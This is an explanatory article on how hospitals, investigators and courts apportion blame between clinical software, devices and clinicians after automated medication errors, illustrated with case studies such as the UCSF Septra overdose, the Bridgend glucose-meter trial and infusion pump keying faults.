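# Apportioning blame between software and clinicians in automated medication errors

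## How software and clinicians share the work of giving a drug

Apportioning blame for an automated medication error means working out how much the software that handled the order and the people who used it each contributed to a wrong dose. Hospitals, regulators, insurers and sometimes courts do this after an incident. It was easier with paper orders, when a doctor wrote a drug chart and a nurse read it and gave the drug. Today an ordering program, a pharmacist, a dispensing machine, a barcode scanner and often a programmable pump come between the doctor and the nurse, and most of them rely on a number supplied by another person or device.

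Hospitals call the whole chain closed-loop medication management. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) compares how it works in the United States and at Helsinki University Hospital, the first hospital in Finland to adopt it.

An infusion of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, passes through every stage. The right dose depends on body weight, and too much causes bleeding. If a doctor wants 18 units per kilogram per hour for a patient who weighs 80 kg, the patient should get 1,440 units an hour. If the bag holds 100 units per milliliter, the pump should run at 14.4 mL an hour.

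### From the order to the pump

The doctor begins in computerized provider order entry (CPOE), the software prescribers use to order drugs. The doctor chooses the drug, dose, frequency and duration. The software lists common doses on the order form and multiplies the chosen rate by the patient's recorded weight. It also runs decision support, which suggests doses, fills in fields and raises alerts about problems such as an allergy, a duplicate drug or a dose too high for failing kidneys. The doctor sees the computed dose and any alerts, and can override most alerts, but only some screens show the weight used to calculate the dose. The software works only from the record, so if a nurse mistyped the weight an hour earlier, it will still calculate a dose from the wrong weight.

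Order entry eliminates bad handwriting and copying mistakes, but it creates new problems. Shermock and colleagues report that ordering errors at the Helsinki hospital increased after the new system arrived between 2018 and 2021. The true size of the increase is unclear because staff had under-reported errors before, and errors also became more visible. Doctors particularly struggled to link orders with different doses for morning and evening. The hospital had not made training in ordering compulsory, and staff were tiring of the alerts.

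In American hospitals, a pharmacist normally reviews each order next, before anyone gives the drug, and checks the dose and route against the patient's age, weight, kidney function and other medicines. Emergencies are the main exception. At Helsinki, pharmacists have mostly reviewed selected high-risk orders, on weekdays and after the fact, so a nurse could give a drug before any pharmacist had reviewed the order. In both settings, pharmacists work from the order and the record, usually without seeing the patient.

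In the United States, an order can be marked "verified" without a pharmacist having reviewed it. Schneider, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) found in *ASHP National Survey of Pharmacy Practice in Hospital Settings* that 73.4% of hospitals used autoverification, in which software releases orders that meet preset rules. The figure is rough because only 21.6% of the 1,497 pharmacy directors they approached replied, but it still gives investigators reason to check whether a pharmacist or software verified an order.

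The drug most often comes from an automated cabinet on the ward, which was the main method for regular doses in 86.1% of the hospitals that Schneider and colleagues surveyed. About 2% of hospitals rely mainly on robots in a central pharmacy, according to the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review. Pharmacy staff decide what goes into the cabinet. The software unlocks drugs that match a verified order, and the nurse takes out what the patient needs. For urgent drugs, the nurse can override the lock, and the override appears in the record so that someone can match it to an order later. Neither the cabinet nor the robot checks whether the order makes sense.

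At the bedside, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's package. The software checks the patient, drug, dose, time and route against the order and records the result in the electronic administration record, a running log of what each patient received. The nurse decides whether to scan at all and whether the order looks right for the patient. What a successful scan confirms depends on the packaging. American hospitals mostly put barcodes on single doses, so a match confirms both the drug and the amount. Helsinki nurses scan the outer box and prepare the dose themselves, so a match confirms only the drug.

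The last step is the pump. Older models accepted only a rate in milliliters per hour, according to *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (2026). A smart pump checks the programmed rate against a drug library, a stored list of limits that the hospital sets for each drug. The nurse can override a soft limit but not a hard one. In many hospitals, the nurse reads the order and types in the settings. In others, the nurse scans the drug and the pump, and the electronic record then sends the settings to the pump. The pump sends its infusion data back to the record.

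Suppose a patient weighs 80 kg, or 176 lb, and somebody enters 176 in a field meant for kilograms. Order entry then computes a heparin rate of 3,168 units an hour, which is 31.7 mL. The pharmacist may notice. The cabinet will release the correct drug and the scan will match. If the pump takes its weight from the same record and its heparin limit is in units per kilogram, it will calculate 18 units per kilogram per hour, exactly what the doctor intended, and give no alert. Shermock and colleagues mention this dependence only in passing, when they write that the bedside scan "relies on correct orders", but it matters a good deal to anyone assigning blame. Most of the checks compare the dose with the order, and very few compare the order with the patient, so they protect the patient less than their number suggests. The people best placed to see that the patient does not weigh 176 kg may never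 see the weight that was entered.

### What counts as an error

Investigators need a term for these events that does not assume who or what was at fault. *About Medication Errors*, from NCC MERP, a national council on reporting and preventing such errors, gives the standard American definition. It defines a medication error as any avoidable event that leads, or could lead, to patient harm or the wrong use of a drug. The council lists products, labeling, procedures and systems as possible sources alongside professional practice, so calling an event a medication error does not imply that a person was at fault.

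An adverse drug event is harm that a patient suffers from a drug, with or without an error. Roughly half of these events are preventable, according to PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The primer also uses heparin as its example. If a doctor prescribes the wrong dose and a pharmacist catches it, or a nurse gives the wrong dose and the patient happens to be fine, the error could have caused harm but did not. PSNet calls this a potential adverse drug event, or near miss. If blood tests reveal the overdose but nobody responds and the patient bleeds, PSNet calls the event ameliorable, because a quicker response would have reduced the harm. The same mistyped weight can end in any of these ways, depending on who happens to look, so the harm done is a poor measure of how bad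 the mistake was.

The term "use error" comes from medical device regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines it as something a user does, or fails to do, that the manufacturer did not expect and that leads to a result the user did not expect. The result must also have caused harm or been capable of causing it, and device failure must not have been its only cause. The definition leaves open whether the user or the design was at fault. The agency lists several sources of use-related hazards, including devices that demand more than their users are able to do and devices that work differently from how users would naturally assume.

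Deliberate misuse is called abnormal use. The agency's 2016 guidance defined it as sabotage or intentional acts that were reckless or broke the rules, where a better interface could not reasonably prevent them. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2026, and the consultancy Research Collective reports that abnormal use now means a conscious, deliberate departure from normal use that the manufacturer has no further reasonable way to control through the interface. Both versions treat a nurse's accidental press of the wrong key as a use error rather than abnormal use.

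A contributing factor is any condition or action that helped cause the incident, whether or not it would have been enough alone. Some contributing factors are errors at the bedside, and others are weaknesses introduced earlier. The distinction goes back to the psychologist James Reason, whose "Swiss cheese" model pictures an organization's defenses as slices with holes in them. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* (2023) summarizes active failures as the errors and violations of frontline workers, and says latent failures include poor management decisions and flawed technological design. These two categories don't correspond to people and software. A pharmacist who sets a pump limit too high in March creates a latent weakness that may do nothing until a nurse mistypes a rate in June, while a software crash during an infusion does its damage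 at the bedside.

### Four questions in the word "blame"

People who ask who was to blame for a wrong dose may be asking any of four questions, each of which needs its own evidence. They may want to know what caused the harm, which depends on what would have happened otherwise. They may want to know whether somebody was culpable, meaning deserving of reproach, which depends on what that person knew and could reasonably have done. They may be asking who is liable under the law. Or they may want to know which change would best prevent a repeat, and that change may have little to do with the person who made the mistake.

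Reason criticized the habit of merging the first two. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* summarizes his objection that a person-centered approach treats errors as moral issues and isolates the act from its surroundings, which makes it very hard to find the conditions that will lead the next person into error. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer the cause of an error from what would have prevented it. *Impact of Electronic Health Record Systems on Prescribing Errors in Pediatric Clinics* concludes that over 83% of the prescribing errors it examined were avoidable with record software that met pediatric recommendations, such as dose-range checks. This is a strong argument for buying better software, but it does not mean that software caused that share of the errors, since a check can stop an error that began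 elsewhere.

### Twenty-five pounds, recorded as kilograms

*A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013), a case published by AHRQ, describes a 17-month-old girl whose parents brought her to an emergency department with an infection around the eye. She weighed 25 lb (11.3 kg), but the triage nurse entered her weight in the electronic record as 25 kg. Based on that weight, the doctors prescribed 225 mg of the antibiotic clindamycin by mouth three times a day. She had her first dose in the department and went home. The next evening her mother, a medical student, saw 25 kg on the discharge papers and called the hospital. The resident on duty cut the dose to 113 mg. By then the girl had taken four of the larger doses. She had mild diarrhea, which passed, and the infection cleared.

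Software of this kind multiplies a recommended daily dose per kilogram by the child's weight, divides the result by the number of doses in a day, and rounds to an amount that a parent can measure. Three doses of 225 mg make 675 mg a day. For a 25 kg child, that is 27 mg per kilogram per day, or 9 mg per kilogram in each dose. For an 11.3 kg child, the same prescription is 59.7 mg per kilogram per day, or 19.9 mg per kilogram in each dose. That is about 2.2 times as much, which is the number of pounds in a kilogram. The dose was wrong even though the software multiplied correctly. The corrected dose is 10 mg per kilogram, slightly above the original 9, perhaps because of rounding or because the resident halved 225.

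The nurse's entry was a but-for cause of the overdose, because without it the girl would have received about half as much. An incident can have several such causes. The record accepted a weight almost twice 12.9 kg, the 98th percentile for a girl of that age, and the doctors then prescribed without catching the discrepancy. Bokser attributes this to automation complacency, a part of what other writers call automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it misses, without adequate checking. Bokser suggests that the mismatch with the toddler in the room would "perhaps" have been obvious if the doctor had needed to write out "25 kilograms, or 55 pounds". The caution is right, because the case report only infers what the doctors overlooked. But if Bokser is right, the software contributed even though its arithmetic was perfect, because it removed the step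 at which a doctor would have had to handle the weight.

The published facts do not support finding anyone culpable. The nurse confused two units in a country that uses both, and nothing in the account suggests recklessness. The doctors are harder to judge because they had the child in front of them. An investigator would want to know whether the ordering screen displayed the weight and how busy the department was that day, but the report includes neither detail. A liability claim over a few days of mild diarrhea would probably be worth little. However, ECRI, an American patient-safety organization, notes that accreditors can cite a hospital for medication-safety failings and that harmed patients can sue it.

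The best way to prevent a repeat is to change the scales and software, rather than the conduct of the nurse or the doctors. Bokser proposes scales that display only kilograms, records that show clinicians only kilograms, scales that send the weight straight to the record, and an alert when an entered weight is far from what the software expects. The problem is common enough to justify these changes. Grissinger reviewed 1,291 reports of weight errors that Pennsylvania facilities filed between December 2008 and November 2015. Of these, 23.2% involved confusion between pounds and kilograms, and 74.8% of all the errors reached the patient. Staff may be more likely to report an error that reached the patient, so the 74.8% figure probably overstates how often the later checks fail.

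*Using a computerized provider order entry system*, an account of ordering software for children, describes a hospital where many patients weighed very little because of chronic illness and a growing number were obese, so a crude weight limit would have triggered alerts constantly and taught doctors to ignore them. The tradeoff is better for catching pounds entered as kilograms. This error multiplies the recorded weight by 2.2, so an alert at 12.9 kg would catch it in any 17-month-old girl whose true weight was above 5.9 kg, which includes nearly every girl of that age. About one healthy girl in fifty would trigger a false alarm, but this would happen at the triage desk, where the nurse could reweigh her immediately.

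## Securing the evidence and reconstructing an order-entry error

In the account of the girl weighed in pounds, Bokser doesn't say whether the ordering screen displayed her weight. An investigator could have found out in a minute by opening the same screen the next morning. A year and two software updates later, it might be impossible to find out. Much of the evidence about an ordering error is easy to collect in the first few days, but ordinary work then destroys it without anyone meaning to hide anything.

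### What to collect first

Investigators should start with the records that change automatically. The ordering software, pharmacy system, drug cabinet and bedside scanner each keep an audit log, a record of who did what and when. The hospital should copy these logs from the original databases, including any entries that the software rejected, and digitally sign the copies at once so that later changes can be detected. It should also record the software version and local configuration. Two hospitals with the same ordering program may have different default units, dose limits, rounding rules and alert thresholds, so the vendor's manual is a poor guide to what a particular doctor saw. A hospital that finds a dangerous setting will want to correct it the same day, but should record the old setting first.

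Staff should also keep the bag, the vials and any device that handled the dose. AHRQ PSNet describes a woman who died minutes after an infusion of phenytoin, an antiseizure drug. Her doctor had correctly ordered 800 mg in the electronic record, but the nurse misread it as 8,000 mg. At 250 mg per vial, the misread dose took 32 vials instead of four. Colleagues who came to resuscitate the patient noticed dozens of vials and a bag labeled with the drug and the dose. If someone had tidied the room first, investigators would have found a correct order in the record and had to infer the dose from an audit of the pharmacy system.

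Next, the investigator should reproduce the screens the user saw, because audit logs rarely store images of them. This requires repeating the order in a test copy of the software, with the same version, configuration and user role, for an invented patient of the same age and weight as the real one. The investigator should photograph each step, including the default units, any alerts, and whatever the user would have had to scroll down to see.

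Investigators should interview the prescriber, the pharmacist, the nurse, and the technical staff who configured or repaired the software. It is better to hear their accounts before showing them the logs, because people may otherwise fit their memories to the timestamps. Often the most useful question is what they expected to happen when they pressed the key.

The investigator then puts all of this on one timeline and looks for disagreements. If a nurse remembers giving a dose at nine and the log shows ten, the nurse may have given the drug at nine and recorded it an hour later.

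| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show | What disappears with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit logs | Which account entered, changed or approved an order, and when | Who was at the keyboard, and what that person meant or noticed | Entries that the system purges, and rejected entries that someone deletes or refiles |
| Version and configuration | The default units, limits and alerts in force that day | Whether anyone relied on them | Settings that an update or repair replaces |
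| Reproduced screens | What the user could have seen | Where the user looked | The old layout |
| Interviews | Intentions, assumptions, interruptions and shortcuts | Exact times and keystrokes | Detail, and memories that hindsight has not yet colored |
| Devices, bags and packaging | What the patient probably received | Why | Anything in the trash, and readings that newer ones overwrite |

### A potassium overdose across two doctors

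*Comprehensive analysis of a medication dosing error related to CPOE* (Horsky, Kuperman and Patel, 2005) applied this combination to an overdose of potassium chloride. Doctors give the drug to patients with low blood potassium, but too much can stop the heart.

One doctor ordered an infusion with 80 milliequivalents (mEq) of potassium in each liter, to run at 75 mL an hour. The doctor meant the patient to have one liter, but the order as entered did not stop the infusion there. It ran for about 36 hours and delivered about 2.7 liters, or 216 mEq instead of 80. A second doctor then took over, mistook a low potassium result from before the treatment for a current one, and ordered another 60 mEq. Including an earlier injection of 40 mEq, the patient received 316 mEq in all.

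Horsky and colleagues reconstructed the sequence of events from the ordering system's usage logs, interviews with the clinicians involved and an inspection of the interface for usability problems. The logs recorded the orders and their times. From the logs alone, it would seem that two doctors had each ordered potassium for a patient who needed it, and that the second had been careless. Only the interviews could show that the first doctor had a one-liter limit in mind and that the second believed an old result was new. But with the interviews alone, inattention would have been the only explanation for two honest lapses. The inspection found features that made such lapses easy, including a confusing display of laboratory results. On its own, it would have produced a list of design flaws with no way to tell which had affected this patient.

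The researchers could connect the three only by comparing them. The first doctor's order and the second doctor's misreading were separate mistakes that made each other more dangerous. The first mistake had left the infusion running, and the second doctor added to it because the screen did not clearly show how old the result was. The researchers attributed the overdose to the results display, difficulties in using the ordering system, gaps in training and weak safeguards. They recommended changes to the layout and training, new alerts, and fixes to the steps in potassium ordering where errors were most likely.

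They also concluded that investigating only the people or only the software would have missed the error's origins. They studied one case, and no other team tried to explain it from the logs alone, so the conclusion is untested. It is still convincing, because usage logs don't record what a doctor believed.

### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

In July 2013, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) tried to order one antibiotic tablet but ordered 38½. Robert Wachter, a physician at the university, reconstructed the case in a five-part series, and MetaFilter's *The Overdose* (2015) reproduces its opening. The patient, 16-year-old Pablo Garcia, had come in for a routine colonoscopy. Because of a rare genetic disease, he took one double-strength Septra tablet twice a day to prevent infections. *Septra PI*, the drug's label, lists 160 mg of trimethoprim and 800 mg of sulfamethoxazole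 in each double-strength tablet. Doctors calculate the dose from the trimethoprim.

The doctor first ordered the drug correctly, at 5 mg per kilogram, because Garcia weighed 38.6 kg and the hospital required doses by weight for children under 40 kg. The software calculated 193 mg. The nearest practical dose was one 160 mg tablet, 17% below the calculated amount. Hospital policy did not let pharmacists round by more than 5% on their own, so the pharmacist asked the doctor to enter the order again as 160 mg.

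The doctor reopened the order and typed 160. The unit beside the field was mg/kg, the default for a child of that weight, and the doctor did not change it. The software did the multiplication:

160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg

6,176 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.6 tablets, rounded to 38½

The number the doctor typed happened to equal the strength of the tablet, so the two cancelled out and the number of tablets matched the patient's weight in kilograms. An investigator who noticed that a 38.6 kg boy had received 38½ tablets could guess the cause before reading the logs.

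The order then passed several checks. The software warned the doctor about the dose, and the doctor dismissed the warning. (Clinicians override most such alerts, and how much blame they deserve for that is a separate question.) The order went back to the pharmacist who had asked for 160. The screen showed that number, but with the wrong unit next to it. The pharmacist also received an alert and approved the order. A pharmacy robot then packed 38½ tablets. At the bedside, the nurse thought the number was strange. But the patient had an unusual disease, the hospital gave unusual treatments, and the scanner confirmed that the tablets matched the order, so the nurse gave them.

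Shortly after midnight, Garcia complained of numbness and tingling all over his body. The symptoms grew worse over the next two hours, and he later had a seizure but survived.

As in the heparin example, the robot and the scan could only confirm that the dose matched the order. The doctor and the pharmacist, who saw the alerts, and the nurse, who had the tablets in hand, were in a better position to catch the error. An audit log would list their approvals and make it look as if all three had agreed that a boy should swallow 38½ tablets. It would not show that the doctor and the pharmacist both believed the order was for one tablet. The investigator needs the interviews to establish that belief, and the screen with its default unit to explain why it survived.

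The configuration matters too. UCSF had chosen to make mg/kg the default unit for lighter children and to send orders back for re-entry over small rounding differences. Both rules were meant to improve accuracy. Together they meant that a doctor had to type a dose in milligrams into a field that defaulted to milligrams per kilogram, to correct a difference of 33 mg. A review that examined only the doctor's keystroke would have left both rules in place.

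### Interface faults worth looking for

An investigator inspecting an ordering screen needs some idea of what tends to go wrong. In 2005, when fewer than one in ten American hospitals had order entry, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues published an early list in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*. They surveyed 261 junior doctors at a 750-bed teaching hospital, interviewed and shadowed staff, and identified 22 ways the software made errors more likely.

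Some errors came from information that the software scattered or presented out of context. For example, the screen listed the tablet sizes that the pharmacy stocked, and doctors took them for dosing advice. If the usual dose of a drug was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy kept 10 mg tablets, some doctors ordered 10 mg. In the previous three months, 73% of the doctors had used the display to find a low dose of a drug they seldom prescribed. Doctors could need 20 screens to see everything one patient was taking, and 72% said this had left them unsure of a patient's drugs.

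Other faults came from software rules that did not match how people worked. Entering a new dose did not cancel the old one, so a patient could receive both. Patients' names were missing from some screens, and 55% of the doctors had found it hard to tell whose orders they were writing. Allergy warnings appeared only after the doctor had placed the order, and the doctors said this encouraged them to leave allergy checks to the pharmacist.

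The figures are out of date. The system mostly had monochrome screens, and the hospital stopped using it in 2004. The doctors were recalling risks and near misses, not confirmed harm, and the survey covered only 10 of the 22 problems. The paper's abstract also overstates the result by reporting that three quarters of the doctors had observed each problem. In the paper's table, nearly half had never had trouble identifying the patient or been late to cancel a drug because of the display. The list is still useful for testing a modern screen. For example, an investigator can change a dose and see whether the old order remains active, or open each page and look for the patient's name.

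Koppel and colleagues also found reasons to doubt the logs. Doctors sometimes placed orders at a terminal where a colleague was still logged in, so the order carried the colleague's name. Nurses said they recorded up to 60% of doses some time after giving them. The system went down for at least 15 minutes two or three times a week, and any order a doctor was typing at that moment was lost. A log from this hospital could therefore show the wrong doctor or the wrong time, or omit an order that someone had tried to enter.

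### When the log has gaps

Police in Wales built a criminal case on entries missing from a hospital database. Nurses on a stroke ward at the Princess of Wales Hospital in Bridgend measured patients' blood glucose with handheld meters, wrote the readings on paper charts, and later docked the meters, which sent the readings to the database. Many of the paper readings from 2012 and 2013 had no match in the database, and the hospital and police concluded that nurses had made them up. Thimbleby, a computer scientist, reports in *Misunderstanding IT* (2018) that the hospital disciplined about 70 nurses. He was an expert witness for two who pleaded not guilty to wilful neglect and went on trial in Cardiff in 2015.

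The judge's ruling in *R v Cahill; R v Pugh* (Crowther, 2017) explains why a missing entry proved so little. When a meter was docked, readings in the expected form went to the main database and the rest went to a reject folder. A reading could be rejected because the hospital network had given a computer a new address, or because a nurse had scanned a staff badge twice instead of scanning the patient's wristband. The double scan was common. Thimbleby counted about 700 cases under 200 staff numbers, a quarter of all staff numbers in the database. The meter still gave a correct reading, and the nurses had no sign that the system would reject it.

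The prosecution relied on an extract from the main database. Its own expert, from ECRI, had asked for the complete original and not received it. The prosecution disclosed the reject folder early on, but nobody grasped its importance until the jury had been sworn in. The court then gave the two sides' experts two days to examine it together. They found 18,546 rejected tests, none of which matched the missing readings. This appeared to help the prosecution, but the experts agreed that the folder had lost a significant amount of data. The rejected tests were oddly distributed over time, the file names suggested deletions, and some files were empty when the system should never have produced an empty file.

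A repair in 2013 was a likely source of the confusion. An engineer from Abbott, which made the meters and the database, came to help with an underpowered server that needed regular restarts. The engineer did not know about the investigation, kept no notes, and moved rejected readings back into the main database before anyone had taken a copy for investigators. By the time of the trial, nobody could tell whether the missing files had gone back into the main database, where a search would have found them, or had been deleted. The judge excluded the database searches because they would prejudice the jury more than they would prove anything. The prosecution offered no further evidence, and the court discharged the two nurses.

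Judge Crowther found only that nobody could prove the database was sound, not that the nurses had done the tests. Thimbleby goes further and writes that a misguided internal act corrupted the data. Three other nurses from the hospital had pleaded guilty. According to the news report *Two nurses jailed for neglect after faking patients' blood glucose test results*, the court jailed two of them, for four and eight months, and gave the third a community order. Some readings may well have been missing because nobody did the tests, but the evidence was not enough to tell these from readings that the system had lost.

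The meters, which both experts thought reliable, might have provided better evidence, but each could hold only about 2,000 readings. The database showed that some had done nearly 5,000 tests, so their earlier readings were gone. Police also failed to seize at least two meters that nurses had docked on the ward during the relevant period. They digitally signed their copy of the data only after someone had exported it by hand to a spreadsheet, so the signature could show only that the spreadsheet had not changed since it was signed. The police work took three years, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *Computers make mistakes lose data and mangle things*, while the experts found the problem with the reject folder in two days.

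A missing entry in the medication administration record suggests that nobody gave the dose only if the system would have captured and kept the entry. An investigator can check this by taking a hundred doses that staff certainly gave that month and counting how many appear in the log. If four are missing, another missing entry is weak evidence that a nurse failed to give a dose.

### The presumption that the computer was right

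Courts in England and Wales presume the opposite, that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Mason, in *The presumption that computers are reliable*, explains that the threshold for challenging this is low in principle, and that after a successful challenge the party relying on the record must prove its integrity. But the evidence for a challenge is hard to get, because the organization that runs the system usually holds it. The Bridgend nurses succeeded because someone noticed a folder in the middle of their trial. Many of the sub-postmasters whom the Post Office accused of fraud, based on its faulty Horizon accounting system, had no such discovery to help them. A hospital's internal inquiry does not have to adopt the presumption, and has good reason not to, because the hospital chose and configured the software and has an interest in the software being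 right.

The Ministry of Justice consulted on changing the presumption from January to April 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The presumption still appears to be the law, and Thimbleby was still arguing for reform that December in *A framework to update the Common Law presumption* (2025).

Even if reform comes, it may not cover every medical record. The Expert Witness Institute (EWI) reports that the ministry wants any change to apply to evidence that software generates, but not to evidence that a device captures or records. A dose calculated by ordering software would probably count as generated. A blood glucose reading seems closer to recorded evidence, so the nurses in Bridgend might have faced the same presumption under the new rule, although the problem there was with how the readings were stored, not how they were measured.

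## Telling a pump fault from a programming error

When an infusion runs at the wrong rate, the hospital usually tests the pump. The test is worth doing, but a pump can pass it even if, on the day of the error, it misregistered a key, failed to show a warning, or ran with tubing that delivered the wrong amount. People still tend to conclude from a pass that the nurse programmed the pump wrongly. This is much like the English courts' presumption that a computer was working.

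### Preserving and testing the pump

Staff should move the patient to another pump, clamp the old tubing, and leave it attached to the old pump and the bag. They should photograph the display before turning the old pump off, because some pumps lose their settings when turned off, according to FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems*. FDA's *Reporting Problems with Infusion Pumps* asks for whatever the display showed, any alarm, the drug, and the model and serial numbers, all of which are easiest to note at the bedside. *Ambulatory Infusion Pumps* (2021), from the medication-safety institute ISMP Canada, advises staff to tag the pump with a description of the problem and keep it out of use until a qualified technician has inspected and tested it.

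Tubing can also make an infusion inaccurate. In 2026, BD, which makes the Alaris pump, warned customers that some of its tubing sets were less accurate than it had claimed, in some cases significantly. The deviations were most common at rates below 1 mL an hour and with single doses of 5 mL or less, according to *FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance* (2026). BD had reported no serious injuries. If a hospital kept the pump but threw away one of these sets, testing the pump would not reveal the tubing's inaccuracy.

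The technician should download the event log first, because testing adds new entries and may push out old ones. The technician should then check the pump for damage. Jamison's *Intravenous Medication Administration Potential for Harm* lists broken, cracked and misloaded pumps as the common themes in the few dozen infusion problems ECRI investigates each year. After taking samples of the fluid left in the old bag and line, the technician can run the pump with a fresh bag and the original tubing. A pump set to 6.8 mL an hour should deliver 3.4 mL in half an hour. The test should use battery power if the pump was running on its battery during the incident.

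The last step is to check the software version, the drug library and any open recalls. The pump may not be running the version the hospital thinks it installed. HFM Magazine's *FDA issues early alerts for certain Baxter, Abiomed products* describes an alert about Baxter pumps that may have had the wrong software.

### Comparing the order, the log and the bag

The investigator can now compare the rate the doctor ordered, the rate in the pump's log, and the amount of fluid missing from the bag. If the order was for 6.8 mL an hour and the infusion ran for five hours, 34 mL should be gone.

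| Rate in the log | Fluid missing | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8 mL/h | 34 mL | The order itself, or the drug and its strength in the bag |
| 68 mL/h | 340 mL | What the nurse keyed, and how the pump handled those keys |
| 6.8 mL/h | 340 mL | Damage, a mechanical fault, badly loaded tubing, or fluid that bypassed the pump's control |

The first row is easy to overlook because both the pump and the nurse did what the order required. ISMP Canada describes a patient whose pain was out of control because the cassette held hydromorphone, a strong opioid, at a tenth of the prescribed strength. Nobody found out for several days. Another patient got too much because staff attached a weaker cassette but kept the old tubing, which was still full of a solution ten times as strong.

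The number in the log can also match the order when the unit does not. In a third case, a doctor ordered hydromorphone in milligrams per hour and someone programmed the pump in milliliters per hour. The patient received ten times the intended dose and died. Pat Baird, an engineer at the pump maker Baxter, reviewed more than 1,000 incident reports for the summit behind AAMI's *Infusing Patients Safely* (2010) and found that putting the right number in the wrong field was a significant type of misprogramming. ECRI lists the layout of the pump's programming screen among the factors that can contribute to it. An investigator should therefore read the whole log entry, including the unit and the field, then look at the screen where the nurse entered it.

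### How one slip becomes a tenfold overdose

The figures in the table come from a real case. *Reducing number entry errors* (Thimbleby and Cairns, 2010) quotes a report about an Alaris pump that ran at 68 mL an hour instead of 6.8. The patient died the next day. The nurse got the blame, although the decimal point key needed a harder press than the digits. A nurse could easily press it without the pump registering it, and the pump gave no feedback.

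Other pumps had different number-entry problems. On the Baxter Colleague, the decimal point stopped working above 100, so a nurse who keyed 100.5 got 1005. The Graseby 3400 restarted the number without warning if the user paused for more than about four seconds, so the same keys could give 1.90 or 9.00. Many devices show "0." before the user types anything, and the display does not change when the user presses the decimal point. If the user then presses 5, the result may be 0.5 or 5, depending on whether the decimal point registered.

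Comparing the log with the order has limited value because most pumps log the number they registered, not the keys the user pressed. Thimbleby and Cairns point out that the nurse in the Alaris case may conceivably have keyed 6.8 correctly. They conclude that ordinary device logs are inadequate for an investigation in which the user might be blamed. A log entry of 68 shows the setting the pump acted on. To investigate what the nurse keyed, the investigator needs a pump model that records each key press and its time, or has to try the likely key sequences on the same pump and see which produce 68.

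Thimbleby and Cairns also tested whether errors would fall if the device rejected malformed numbers, such as those with two decimal points. They took every number from 0.01 to 99.99, simulated random slips in keying it, and counted how often the result was wrong by a factor of ten or more. Rejecting malformed numbers stopped between 33% and 55% of these errors, depending on how often they assumed a finger hit the wrong key and how often that key ended the entry early. No nurses took part, and the researchers acknowledge that real users might find ways around the block. Rejecting malformed numbers would not have helped the Alaris patient, because 68 is well formed, but a limit in the drug library might have. Thimbleby, Oladimeji and Cairns (2015), in *Unreliable numbers*, used similar simulations to compare designs and found that many widely used ones cause errors that better designs would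 avoid.

Programming the pump directly from the electronic record removes most opportunities for keying errors, but the order itself can still be wrong. Lancaster General Hospital in Pennsylvania told the AAMI summit that this automation also cut setup from 17 steps to seven.

### Why "no fault found" does not mean "user error"

An investigation may find a malfunction, either because a technician reproduces it or because the fluid delivered does not match the logged settings. It may find that the pump worked as designed, as it did when a Canadian patient received four days of the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil in four hours. Or there may be too little evidence to tell. Technicians can write "no fault found" in either of the last two cases, and readers often take it to mean that the user made a mistake.

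Some faults are intermittent. The FDA describes "key bounce", in which a pump occasionally registers one press as two, so that 10 mL an hour becomes 100. Suppose a key did this once in 1,000 presses. A technician who pressed it 500 times would have a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000, the technician would need about 3,000 presses without a bounce, and few hospitals will test a key that many times.

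A pump that worked as designed may still have been badly designed. In one of the FDA's examples, a message warns that the syringe holds too little for the programmed dose, then says "PRESS CONFIRM". The user cannot tell whether this confirms the warning or the settings. On another pump, the start key was next to the power key. A log would show a nurse confirming a setting or switching off a pump, which someone who had never seen the device would take for carelessness.

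Sometimes nobody can establish what happened. Participants at the AAMI summit agreed that manufacturers often cannot find the root cause of a pump incident because they cannot get or analyze the data. AHRQ PSNet's *PCA Overdose* describes a patient who died after an apparent opioid overdose. Nobody ever worked out how it happened, which the expert commentator says is common in such cases. An investigator should then write "cannot tell" and list the missing evidence. Blaming the nurse by default would leave any fault in the pump uncorrected when the next patient uses it.

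### A death after a cesarean

A healthy 19-year-old woman died from a morphine overdose in hospital about nine and a half hours after giving birth by cesarean section. She was using a patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump, which gives a dose of painkiller when the patient presses a button. The pump enforces a wait between doses and a limit on the total. A team of engineers and an anesthesiologist obtained her records, the autopsy and the interviews from a criminal investigation, and published their analysis in 2003.

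The order was for 2 mg of morphine per dose, at least six minutes apart, up to 30 mg in four hours. The usual cassette, with 1 mg per milliliter, was unavailable, so a nurse used one with 5 mg per milliliter. The nurse had to enter the concentration, and the factory setting of the pump, an Abbott Lifecare 4100, offered 1 mg per milliliter first. If the nurse accepted that value, each "2 mg" dose contained 10 mg, and the four-hour limit was useless because the pump would count 30 mg only after emptying the 30 mL cassette.

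Nobody could confirm this from the pump's log, which could store 200 events, because the hospital had left the pump in service and the record was gone. Technicians tested 75 of the hospital's 76 pumps of that model and found no fault that could explain an overdose. They could not find the remaining pump, and the published account does not say whether it was hers.

The best evidence for a programming error came from the cassette. About an hour before the woman was pronounced dead, a nurse had read 20 mg on the display. The autopsy found 23 mL missing from the cassette, and the team calculated that about 20 mL, or 100 mg, had gone by the time of that reading. Programming the wrong concentration would produce exactly this five-to-one ratio. The argument is strong, although the laboratory measured 3.8 mg per milliliter in the remaining fluid, not the 5 mg the calculation assumes, and the team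 did not explain the difference. They concluded that a programming error was probably the main factor, but listed tampering and a second nurse's response as possible contributors. That nurse had checked the dose, interval and limit on the pump, but not the concentration, and had no key to open it and read the label.

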